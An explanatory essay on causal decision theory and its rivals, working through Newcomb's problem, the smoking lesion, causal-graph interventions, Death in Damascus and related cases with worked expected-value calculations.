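# Causal decision theory and its causal-graph successors: do the alternatives require acausal reasoning?

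## Newcomb's problem and the causal graphs used to analyse it

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. Two versions have competed since the 1970s. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act whose effects one expects to be best. Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. They usually agree. For example, both recommend studying for an exam, because studying raises the chance of passing and is also good news about that chance. They disagree when an act is a sign of something good that it does not cause.

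Newcomb's problem is the standard case of this kind. Several later theories use the causal decision theorist's diagrams of causes and effects but reach the evidential theorist's answer to the problem. Acausal reasoning means weighing an option partly by events that the option does not physically cause. Whether these theories need it to reach that answer depends on where they put the choice in the diagram and what the arrows stand for.

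### The two problems

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which defends one of the later theories, uses the figures given here. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice and left. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and otherwise put nothing in it. The agent knows all of this.

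| | Forecast: one box (B is full) | Forecast: two boxes (B is empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that the contents of box B are already fixed, and in each column the agent who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more. Decision theorists call this dominance. The case for one-boxing is that the forecast is nearly always right, and when it is, agents who take one box get $1,000,000 while those who take both get $1,000.

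Martin Gardner put the problem to the readers of *Scientific American* in 1973, and Nozick went through the first 148 letters that tried to resolve it. Gardner reported in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) that 89 readers would take one box, 37 would take both, and 22 proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory. Many one-boxers thought the two-boxers were hoping to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that this was too simple, because a two-boxer expects to go home with $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is best.

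The puzzle does not need a near-perfect predictor. Suppose the prediction is right with probability r, whichever way the agent chooses. One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 × r on average, and two-boxing yields $1,000 × r + $1,001,000 × (1 − r). These are equal at r = 0.5005, as many of Gardner's correspondents calculated. The expected-value argument for one-boxing therefore conflicts with the dominance argument for two-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss.

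Nozick supported two-boxing with a parallel case. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died in his thirties of a hereditary disease, and anyone who inherits the gene for it also inherits an inclination towards scholarship. The son somewhat prefers an academic career to one in professional baseball, but he could reason that he should play baseball because choosing scholarship would be a sign that he carries the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the father's identity is already settled and the son's choice of career cannot change it.

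The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms (1980), is now the usual example of this type. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion gains the equivalent of $1,000 by smoking and $1,000,000 by not dying of cancer. Most people's first reaction is that she may as well smoke. If Newcomb's problem has the same form, that reaction supports taking both boxes. But Nozick pointed out that whatever makes such cases clear and Newcomb's problem hard might also make the right choices differ.

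### Expected utility

Both theories rank acts by expected utility, an average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

Dollars stand in for utility throughout. The probabilities have to vary with the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who ignores this. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying changes how likely he is to pass.

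The word "if" in the formula still needs interpreting. Following the philosopher James Joyce, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the rival theories as differing only in how they read it. An obvious reading is conditional probability. P(o | a) is the probability that o and a both hold, divided by the probability that a holds, which is roughly the share of a-cases in which o occurs. But conditional probability measures evidence, and a can be evidence for o without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, although the first toss does not affect the second.

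### Graphs and interventions

To keep evidence and influence apart one needs a way of writing down which is which. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, with no trail of arrows leading from a variable back to itself. The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X. The network fits a probability distribution if the joint probability of all the variables is the product, over the variables, of each one's probability given its parents:

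P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

Arrows in these graphs need not represent causation. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw Newcomb's problem as a Bayesian network with an arrow from the agent's decision to the prediction, although the prediction came earlier. This arrow represents only a correlation between the two.

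In a causal graph every arrow has to mean that one variable directly influences another, and that arrow must go. Turning it round does not help, because altering the forecast after it was made would not alter what the agent does. Something else has to explain why act and forecast match, and the usual candidate is a common cause, a variable with a causal path to each of them. In Newcomb's problem the common cause is the agent's predisposition to take one box or two, which the predictor studied and which later issues in her choice. The graph then has two branches:

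- Predisposition → Act → Payoff
- Predisposition → Prediction → Box B → Payoff

The agent's predisposition causes both her act and the prediction, so the two are correlated. But someone who already knew her predisposition for certain would learn nothing more about the prediction by watching which boxes she takes. Philosophers say that the predisposition "screens off" the act from the prediction.

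An intervention on a variable X, written do(X = x), sets X to x by overriding its normal causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. On the graph, it deletes the arrows into X. In the product above, it removes the factor for X, keeps all the others, and gives probability zero to any combination in which X is not x. The change can then affect only variables downstream of X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter set the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. If the knob is on high and someone forces the flame to low regardless of the gas level, the meat comes out rare and the knob stays on high. A cook who sees a low flame and knows of no interference will also expect rare meat, but will conclude that the knob is on low.

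### Conditioning and intervening on Newcomb's problem

The same contrast divides the two theories over the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares let the predisposition match the act exactly and let the forecast match the predisposition 99% of the time. Conditioning on an act then means reasoning back from the act to the predisposition, and forward again from the predisposition to the forecast and the contents of box B:

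- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

(Their paper prints $999,000 for one box in one passage, which is a slip; a later calculation in the same paper has the right figure.)

An intervention on the act removes the arrow from Predisposition to Act, and with it the route back to the forecast. Box B is not downstream of the act, so its chance of being full keeps whatever value p it had before:

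- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever the value of p. The agent's expected payoff from either choice still depends on p, and p depends on which choice she expects to make, because she knows how accurate the predictor is.

| What the agent expects to do | p | Value of do(one box) | Value of do(two boxes) |
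|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly take both | about 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Either, with equal chances | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Almost certainly take one | about 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

In the top row, the agent knows that she is a two-boxer. She values two-boxing at $11,000 whether she conditions or intervenes, but she values one-boxing at $990,000 if she conditions and $10,000 if she intervenes. The theories disagree about what would have happened if she had one-boxed, so no record of what she actually won can settle the matter.

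Both sets of numbers could be measured, as MacDermott and colleagues explain. To get the conditional figures, an observer watches many similar agents choose for themselves and averages each group's winnings, which come to about $990,000 for the one-boxers and $11,000 for the two-boxers. To get the interventional figures, an experimenter assigns the choices at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. Full boxes would then turn up equally often in both groups, and those told to take both boxes would average $1,000 more. An agent deciding what to do has to judge whether her own situation is more like the observation or the experiment.

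### Evidential decision theory and its verdicts

EDT calculates expected utility using probabilities conditional on the act, so it ranks acts by the first pair of figures. It recommends taking one box, because learning that one had done so would be excellent news about box B. Allan Gibbard and William Harper saw in 1978 that the same probabilities and arithmetic apply to the smoking lesion, with the lesion replacing the predisposition, smoking replacing two-boxing, and survival replacing the full box. Refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so an agent who follows EDT refrains, even though she knows that refraining will not protect her. CDT uses the intervention on the act, which does not change the chance of cancer, so it recommends smoking and taking both boxes.

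Evidential decision theorists can answer the smoking lesion problem with the tickle defence, due to Ellery Eells. If the lesion leads to smoking by way of a craving, the agent can notice the craving before she decides. The craving then screens off her choice from the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence of disease and EDT lets her smoke. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that a version of EDT built on this defence also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it does not suit anyone drawn to EDT because it takes only one. They also think the lesion problem is "badly confused", because it requires an agent who is ignorant of her own desires and a correlation that could not exist in a population of EDT agents, none of whom would smoke. This weakens the problem as a refutation of EDT, though it is still a useful test of whether a theory treats a lesion differently from a predictor.

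EDT also has trouble with an agent who is certain that she will take both boxes. She cannot condition on taking one, because the definition of conditional probability would require dividing by zero. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation, she does not consider that option. Intervening avoids the problem because it overwrites the probability of the act instead of dividing by it.

### Where to intervene

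Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, conclude that much of the dispute is misplaced, because one side conditions on an event and the other on an action to bring that event about, and these are different propositions with different probabilities. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, takes up their proposal that causal decision theory should be understood in terms of interventions. Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that "intervene" is a technical term here, and that a genuine choice need not be an intervention in that sense.

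The do-operator also does not specify which variable to set. In the graph above, whose arrows are all causal, intervening on Predisposition instead of Act puts both branches downstream of the intervention. Setting the predisposition to one-boxing is then worth $990,000 and setting it to two-boxing is worth $11,000. These are the same figures that conditioning gave, and no step in the calculation runs against the direction of causation. But the same move on the smoking graph would have the agent deliberating about whether to have a lesion, which she cannot decide. Anyone who moves the intervention upstream needs to explain why the upstream variable is up to the agent in Newcomb's problem but not in the smoking case.

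Another way to enlarge the graph is to change what its arrows mean. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish a physical notion of causality from a logical one. Suppose two machines run identical source code. A physical intervention changes how the code compiles on only one machine. A logical intervention changes how the code compiles wherever it exists, so both machines behave differently even though no signal passes between them. If a fuller graph of either kind makes one-boxing the best choice, the question is whether an agent who relies on it is reasoning about causes or about something else.

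## What causal decision theory tells an agent to weigh

Philosophers have formulated causal decision theory in several ways since the 1970s. In every version, the agent holds fixed whatever her act does not influence and compares her options on that basis. The versions differ in how they determine what to hold fixed. If the agent's causal graph is redrawn, whether she is still reasoning about causes depends on what the new graph includes.

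### Counterfactuals

In 1972 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested, in a letter to his colleague David Lewis, that the "if" in the expected-utility formula should be a counterfactual, a statement of what would happen if the agent performed a given act. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, worked the suggestion out. With a □→ o short for "if the agent were to do a, o would result", their formula is

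EU(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) × U(o).

It measures how well an act serves the agent's goals, and they distinguished it from the average that EDT uses.

Counterfactuals can be read in more than one way, though. Suppose the predictor never errs, and someone has taken both boxes and received $1,000. Gallow observes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that many people can hear either of two remarks about her as true. The first is that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have $1,000,000. The second is that if she had taken one box, it would still have been empty and she would have nothing. The first remark involves backtracking, which is reasoning from an act to what must have come before it. CDT needs the second reading, on which only the act and the things it influences change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example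 of a person at the edge of a cliff, who should not suppose that if she were to jump, she would have a parachute.

Gibbard and Harper's formula also requires a fact of the matter about what each act would lead to. Gallow's example is a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If nothing settles how the coin would land, it is false that the bettor would lose $99 and false that she would lose $100. Both counterfactuals get probability zero, so the formula gives this terrible bet a value of zero, the same as declining it.

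### Lewis's formula

Lewis's version, from 1981, avoids the trouble with the coin. It starts from dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She need not know which one is true. She gives each a probability and averages:

EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(a & K), summed over the dependency hypotheses K.

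A hypothesis may specify only the chances that each act would produce. In the coin case, the hypothesis gives heads a one-half chance if she bets, and the bet is worth −$99.50.

In Newcomb's problem three hypotheses are worth writing down.

| Dependency hypothesis | Probability | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box B is full whichever she takes | p | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
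| Box B is empty whichever she takes | 1 − p − q | $0 | $1,000 |
| Her act makes box B full if she takes one and empty if she takes both | q | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

She sets q at zero because the bottom row describes causal influence, and nothing in the story lets her act affect the forecast. The predictor's good record is evidence only of a correlation, so it gives her no reason to make q large. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Intervening on the act in the causal graph gave the same figures.

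P(K) is not conditioned on the act, so the same probabilities apply to both columns. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that causal theorists can accept that one-boxing is evidence of a full box. Causal and evidential theorists can agree on every probability, conditional or not, and disagree only about which ones to use when calculating expected utility.

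The formula can give the wrong answer if the agent's act affects which state holds. Suppose she divides the possibilities into "the forecast is right", with probability 0.99, and "the forecast is wrong", with probability 0.01. One-boxing then averages $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, even though the calculation uses no conditional probabilities. But her act affects whether the forecast is right, because if the predictor has forecast one box, taking both makes the forecast wrong. Lewis therefore allowed only dependency hypotheses as states, and causation enters his theory through this restriction. Joyce and others later devised formulas that give the same answer however one divides the possibilities.

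### Causal factors, supposition and graphs

Brian Skyrms preferred not to rely on counterfactuals that he had not analysed. He divided the world into factors outside the agent's influence at the time of decision, K, and factors she may influence, C:

EU(a) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(C | K & a) × U(C & K & a), with the outer sum over K and the inner sum over C.

The inner sum can use ordinary conditional probability, as EDT does, because K already includes any common cause of the act and C that lies beyond the agent's influence. Given K, any remaining correlation between the act and C should reflect the act's influence on C. In Newcomb's problem, K includes the forecast and the contents of box B, which together with the act determine the payoff.

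Joyce (1999) treats supposing that an act occurs as a basic notion. To suppose an act causally, the agent uses a procedure called imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world where she does something else to nearby worlds where she performs the act. Causal relations determine which worlds count as nearby. For example, if an agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, supposing that she takes one box moves the 50% probability of taking two to nearby worlds where she takes one.

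| Possible world | Probability at the start | Conditional on one box | Imaged on one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, B full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| One box, B empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Two boxes, B full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, B empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on one-boxing removes the two-box worlds and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Imaging on one-boxing moves the probability of each two-box world to the one-box world with the same box contents, so the probability of a full box stays at 0.50. One-boxing is then worth $500,000, and two-boxing, calculated the same way, is worth $501,000.

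Joyce's approach also assumes less than Lewis's. Joyce thinks that nothing in the actual world determines an exact chance that a child one never had would have grown up to be a dentist. If such chances are sometimes indeterminate, an agent cannot always list the chances each act would produce, but she may still be able to say within limits how likely an outcome would be.

The graphical form replaces the nearby worlds with arrows. It evaluates an act by

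E[U | do(a), x] = Σ P(o | do(a), x) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o,

where x is whatever the agent has observed before acting. She conditions on x and intervenes on a. If she had noticed the predictor looking pleased, for instance, she might raise p, but two-boxing would keep its $1,000 lead. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, explains how close this is to imaging. In a graph without loops, where the background conditions and the mechanisms together determine everything else, an intervention moves the probability of each set of background conditions from the world they would normally produce to the one they produce under the intervention. That is imaging, with the graph to say where the probability goes.

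Lewis thought the differences between causal theorists were small compared with what they shared. Brad Armendt agrees that the early versions are very much alike in spirit, but considers the differences philosophically significant. Gallow shows that, in the order counterfactual, Lewis, Joyce, each formula is more general than the one before, and that all three give the same values when it is determinate what each act would lead to. All the versions recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

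They also agree on a case that tests the usual summary of CDT, that one should choose the act with the best effects. Brian Hedden imagines someone who wants a window broken and sees that another person's rock is about to break it. If she makes the effort to throw her own rock, it will knock the other aside and break the window instead. Her throw would cause the window to break, which is a good effect. But the window will break whether or not she throws, so by every formula above she should save her effort. Hedden and Gallow both take the theory to be about the difference an agent's act makes, but they disagree about its name. Hedden concludes that "counterfactual decision theory" would be better. Gallow keeps the old name because the causal relation the theory's founders had in mind is influence, and her throw has no influence on whether the window breaks.

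### The dominance argument

The case for taking both boxes does not need any probabilities. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Box B is either full or empty.
2. If it is full, taking both boxes gets the agent $1,000 more than taking one.
3. If it is empty, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one.
4. Whether it is full or empty does not depend causally on which boxes she takes.
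5. If one option is better than another in every possible state, and the states do not depend causally on the choice between them, the agent should prefer it.

So she should take both.

Premise 4 distinguishes this argument from the one made by the student who decided not to study for his exam. His argument has the same form, but studying influences whether he passes, so premise 5 does not apply to him.

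An evidential theorist can accept the first four premises but rejects the fifth. She replaces it with a stricter principle that also requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the act, which the contents of box B are not. Anyone who wants to recommend taking one box on causal grounds has to deny premise 4 instead, for whatever they regard as the thing chosen.

The predictor's accuracy is not part of any of the premises. Some philosophers think that an agent facing a perfect predictor should take one box, since the choice would be between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The causal theorist Howard Sobel disagreed, because an agent who takes one box is certain to get $1,000,000 but would still have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both.

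### One rule and two views of the act

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that the two sides can disagree about premise 5 without having different standards of rational choice. On their proposal, both sides can follow the same rule, maximising expected utility conditional on what one would be bringing about. The two sides differ over whether the agent's act is an intervention or an ordinary event with ordinary causes.

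Adding a switch to the graph, with an arrow into Act, makes the proposal concrete. While the switch is off, the agent's predisposition produces her act. When it is set to "one box" or "two boxes", the switch alone determines the act. An agent who thinks she is intervening conditions on the switch's setting. The setting carries no information about her predisposition, so she calculates the same expected payoffs as the causal theorist and takes both boxes. An agent who sees her choice as a product of her predisposition conditions on the act with the switch off. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two.

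On this account, the disagreement is about how choices come about, and an agent could be unsure how her own choice comes about. Suppose she gives probability w to her choice being an intervention, whichever option she takes. Under the shared rule, one-boxing is better by (1 − w) × $979,000 − w × $1,000. This is positive unless w is above roughly 0.999, so even a slight doubt that she is intervening would lead her to take one box.

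This doubt does not affect Lewis's agent. She can be sure that her predisposition will produce her choice and still take both boxes, because the probabilities in his formula do not vary with the act. It is therefore doubtful that Meek and Glymour have described what every causal theorist believes. An agent may not need the belief they describe, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 1996 that an agent should pretend that her act is free of causal influence. This pretence would give her causal decision theory's figures without committing her to a view about where her choices come from.

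Huttegger models deliberation as a process and reaches a related division. As an agent deliberates, she learns which way she is leaning, revises her estimate of what is in the box, and reconsiders. In his models, she can take into account all the evidence her act would provide before she acts, and EDT and CDT then agree. They still conflict only when she expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

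### Is intervening a kind of conditioning?

Huber argues that an intervention is itself a form of conditioning, provided that the agent conditions on everything she knows. The difference lies in how one averages over the causes of the act. Write c for a possible state of those causes. Then

- conditioning on the act alone gives P(o | a) = Σ P(o | a, c) × P(c | a)
- intervening gives P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | a, c) × P(c).

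Conditioning and intervening differ only in the weights they give the values of c, which in Newcomb's problem is the agent's predisposition. Suppose that people very occasionally act against their predisposition, so that every combination of predisposition and act has some probability, and that the agent thinks the two predispositions equally likely. The box is full with probability 0.99 if she is predisposed to one-box and 0.01 if she is predisposed to two-box. Conditioning on her taking one box puts nearly all the weight on the one-boxing predisposition, so the probability of a full box is about 0.99. Intervening leaves the weights at one half each, which gives a probability of 0.50.

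On Huber's reading, the weights in the intervention formula reflect the agent's total evidence, which includes the fact that she made the act happen as well as the fact that it happened. He concludes that the form of CDT that descends from Meek and Glymour is a kind of EDT. But the agent still needs causal information to apply the formula, because she must know which variables cause her act. Another of Huber's versions needs less causal information, but she must still know which variables have causes within the model. An evidential theorist who denies that she is intervening will keep the other weights and take one box.

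Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, defends the need for causal information with examples that don't involve predictors. Evidential theorists usually handle misleading correlations by holding another variable constant, as the tickle defence does with the smoker's craving. Vassend replies that, in causal terms, this amounts to finding the common causes and conditioning on them. But if smoking did cause cancer by leaving tar in the lungs, holding the amount of tar constant would hide the danger, and the correlations alone may not show whether a variable is a common cause or an intermediate step.

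He also contends that the strategy sometimes fails altogether. In his examples, the best act is clearly one that will not influence the outcome the agent wants. He argues that EDT cannot represent this, because under EDT an act is never best if the agent thinks it has no influence on that outcome.

An evidential theorist could answer that her theory only tells people to use conditional probabilities and leaves open how they arrive at them. Vassend has three replies. First, if any method is allowed, the difference between EDT and CDT disappears. Second, real agents often have no precise probabilities and have to decide by the sort of inference he describes. Third, a theory of rational action should explain why an act is best as well as identify it. The first reply is a partial concession, because it implies that the evidential theorist can match the causal theorist's verdicts if she may use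 causal knowledge to set her probabilities. She would then be relying on that knowledge even though it does not appear in her formula.

### Causation and time

Yudkowsky, in *Causal decision theories*, explains CDT by a procedure that runs forwards in time. One imagines the universe as it will be at the moment of acting, changes only the physical act, and lets the laws of physics determine what follows. This works well in everyday cases, but the formulas above do not refer to temporal order. Lewis and Skyrms mention the time of decision to identify the choice whose influence is at issue, but they set no limit on when its effects may occur. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, also uses a causal criterion, holding constant the facts that the agent's decision does not causally affect.

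The bottom row of the table for Lewis's formula covers the case where an effect can come before its cause. Suppose the agent thinks there is some chance q that the predictor has a device by which her act causes the earlier forecast. The expected value of one-boxing then exceeds that of two-boxing by q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so CDT would recommend one-boxing if q were above one in a thousand. She would still be reasoning about causes, even though the effect she hoped for was in the past.

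CDT can require an agent to hold future events constant when comparing its options. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If the players think exactly alike, each one's cooperation is strong evidence of the other's. CDT still recommends not cooperating if they are isolated from each other, because neither can influence what the other does. The recommendation is the same whether the other player moved yesterday or will move tomorrow.

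CDT is harder to apply when an agent has reliable news about a future event that her choice could influence. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that such cases raise no new problem for CDT. He thinks some of the difficulties are problems for theories of what it is to suppose that an act occurs.

CDT can also include the past in an act's outcome. Theorists have defined an outcome as a whole possible world, as everything that happens after the act, or as only what the act influences. If the agent assigns utility to whole worlds, past events count towards that utility. But within each dependency hypothesis, the parts of the past that she cannot influence are the same whichever act she chooses, so they give her no reason to prefer one act to another.

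When two-boxers argue that the forecast has already been made, they also assume that no act can influence earlier events. Almost everyone accepts this about the actual world, and it is the usual justification for premise 4 of the dominance argument. The agent brings this assumption about causation to the theory, along with her other beliefs.

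## Problems with treating the act as uncaused

Intervening on an act cuts it off from the agent's predisposition, and so from any prediction based on it. This doesn't affect CDT's ranking of the options in Newcomb's problem, which is unusual because the ranking is the same whatever the agent believes about box B. In other cases the better act depends on what the agent expects to do, and she can keep changing her mind or turn down a cheap chance of saving her life.

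### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper popularized the standard example. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, and Death, who works from an appointment book, finds him there. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the book is based on a perfect prediction of what each person will do, and the agent knows this. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing costs $1,000.

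| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Because the prediction is perfect, she dies whatever she does. She gets $0 if she stays and −$1,000 if she pays for the journey, so EDT recommends staying.

CDT treats Death's location as fixed, since her act does not influence it. Let s be the probability she gives to staying. She knows that Death will be wherever she is, so s is also the probability that Death goes to Damascus. The two acts are then worth

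- Stay: (1 − s) × $1,000,000
- Flee: s × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

If she is 90% sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so she should flee. But once she sees this, she expects to flee, and so expects Death to be in Aleppo. If s drops to 0.1, staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing $99,000, so she should stay. Whenever she is fairly confident that she will be in one city, the other looks better.

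### Deliberating to an equilibrium

James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius both deal with this instability by treating deliberation as a process, as Brian Skyrms had done. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, set out Joyce's version. The agent thinks of herself as someone who chooses the better option. If fleeing looks better, that is evidence that she will flee, and therefore evidence about where Death is. She should take this evidence into account before she acts. So she becomes somewhat more confident that she will flee, recalculates, and repeats the process until the results give her no reason to change s. This happens when the two acts are worth the same:

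(1 − s) × $1,000,000 = s × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so s = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005.

She ends up giving staying a probability of 50.05%. Staying is then worth 0.4995 × $1,000,000 = $499,500, and fleeing is worth 0.5005 × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is also $499,500. (Yudkowsky and Soares's figure is $500,500, because they count the $1,000 as a gain from staying.)

Joyce says the agent may then go to either city. Arntzenius thinks CDT settles only what she should believe about her choice, not which act is rational. Levinstein and Soares find this view unattractive because they want a decision theory to guide action. If she can toss a mental coin of any bias, she will want one that keeps her in Damascus 50.05% of the time, but by assumption Death can predict the result of that toss too.

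Joyce's method works better in some other unstable cases, such as one by Andy Egan in which an agent can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would much rather live with psychopaths than die. The more she expects to press it, the worse pressing looks, so she ends up highly confident that she won't. Levinstein and Soares consider this close to the right answer.

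In Damascus, though, the method has her value both acts as if she had about an even chance of survival, when she is certain to die. It also permits her to spend $1,000 on a journey that she knows will not save her. Causal theorists can reply that the $499,500 is a way of comparing the two acts while keeping Death's location fixed, not a forecast of what she will get. Whichever city she chooses, she would have lived if she had gone to the other. Gibbard and Harper accepted that in such a case any choice will turn out to have been the wrong one.

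### A coin that Death cannot predict

The reply is harder to accept when the agent has a way out. Arif Ahmed devised such a case in 2014, and it carries over to the figures above. Someone offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. If she buys it, she stays on heads and flees on tails, and Death can do no better than chance at predicting how it will land. The coin gives her a 50% chance of survival, so it is worth

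0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499,499.

The value CDT gives the coin does not depend on s. Whatever s is, CDT gives at least one of the other two acts a higher value, of $499,500 or more. So in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, an agent who follows CDT refuses to pay a dollar for the coin and dies.

CDT's mistake, if it is one, is therefore in how it values the predictable acts, not the coin. It values those acts at half a million dollars even though the agent is certain that they will leave her dead. Levinstein and Soares direct the objection at Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of CDT, and allow that some other version might recommend buying the coin.

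Turning down the coin means missing a gain. Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT's errors of this kind can also be used to drain an agent of money, but they give no details. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer describe one way to do this in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. The seller has already predicted her choice, with 75% accuracy, and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy. She has no source of randomness that he cannot predict.

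The seller never expects her to buy both boxes, so at least one contains $3. At least one box therefore has a probability of one half or more of being full. By CDT's calculation, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, which is better than buying nothing. But whichever box she buys is full only 25% of the time, so on average she loses $0.25. She can work this out in advance and still buy, because CDT does not use the probability that a box is full given that she buys it. Joyce's method does not help her, because if she deliberates until she is equally likely to buy either box, each still looks worth at least $0.50.

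### Imagining that a perfect predictor has erred

Yudkowsky and Soares trace these problems to what they call impossible interventions. An agent who follows CDT and has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor thinks that she would have left with nothing if she had taken one, but in that case the predictor would have been wrong. In Death in Damascus, too, she survives only if Death's book is mistaken. In both cases, an agent following CDT imagines that a predictor she knows to be perfect makes an error on just this decision.

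"Cheating Death in Damascus" argues that causal decision theory (CDT) makes the agent set aside what she knows when she compares her options. She knows that Death will find her whichever city she chooses, and that tossing a coin would give her an even chance of escaping. Under functional decision theory, which the paper defends, she intervenes on the output of her decision function instead of on the act, so the entry in Death's appointment book changes along with her choice.

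Levinstein and Soares add a case that does not depend on how an agent deliberates. Death has again predicted where the agent will be, and surviving is worth $1,000 to her. She can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or she can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501.

| | Death goes to Aleppo | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Olympus |
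|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than either alternative in every column, and her choice does not influence which column she is in, so the dominance principle rules out climbing. But Death will be wherever she goes, so climbing gets her $500 and the other two options get her nothing. Levinstein and Soares conclude that every standard version of CDT gives the wrong answer here. The only exception they know of is Wolfgang Spohn's version, which also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

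A causal theorist may not be troubled by Olympus, which has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The agent who climbs leaves with more, but she would have had $1,000 if she had gone to Damascus. Anyone who takes both boxes has already accepted this reasoning. The case is more likely to move people who are undecided about Newcomb's problem but feel sure that the agent should climb.

Gallow thinks such verdicts seem so clear because the agent is under an illusion of control. In his example, two boxes have the same contents. Each holds $100 if an accurate predictor foresaw the agent taking the left one, and $10 if the predictor foresaw her taking the right one. Many people feel that she should take the left box, and EDT would have her pay up to $90 to do so. But an onlooker who could see inside both boxes would consider that money wasted, because she could get the same sum from the other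 box for free. According to Gallow, the agent can make herself confident that the boxes hold $100 by leaning towards the left box, and she mistakes this for control over what is in them.

The same test counts against buying the coin. An onlooker who could read Death's book would never tell the agent to buy the coin, since he could always name the safe city. But she cannot get his advice, and she is certain that if she chooses without the coin, she will choose the wrong city. Gallow's diagnosis explains why a causal theorist would discount the intuition that she should buy the coin, but it does not make declining look more sensible to someone who doesn't already accept CDT.

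### Determinism

Death's perfect foresight is fictional, but if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together already settle what everyone will do. Suppose an agent does not raise her arm. If she had raised it, either the past or the laws would have been different. Both options sound strange, and CDT needs an account of what she should hold fixed when she considers raising her arm.

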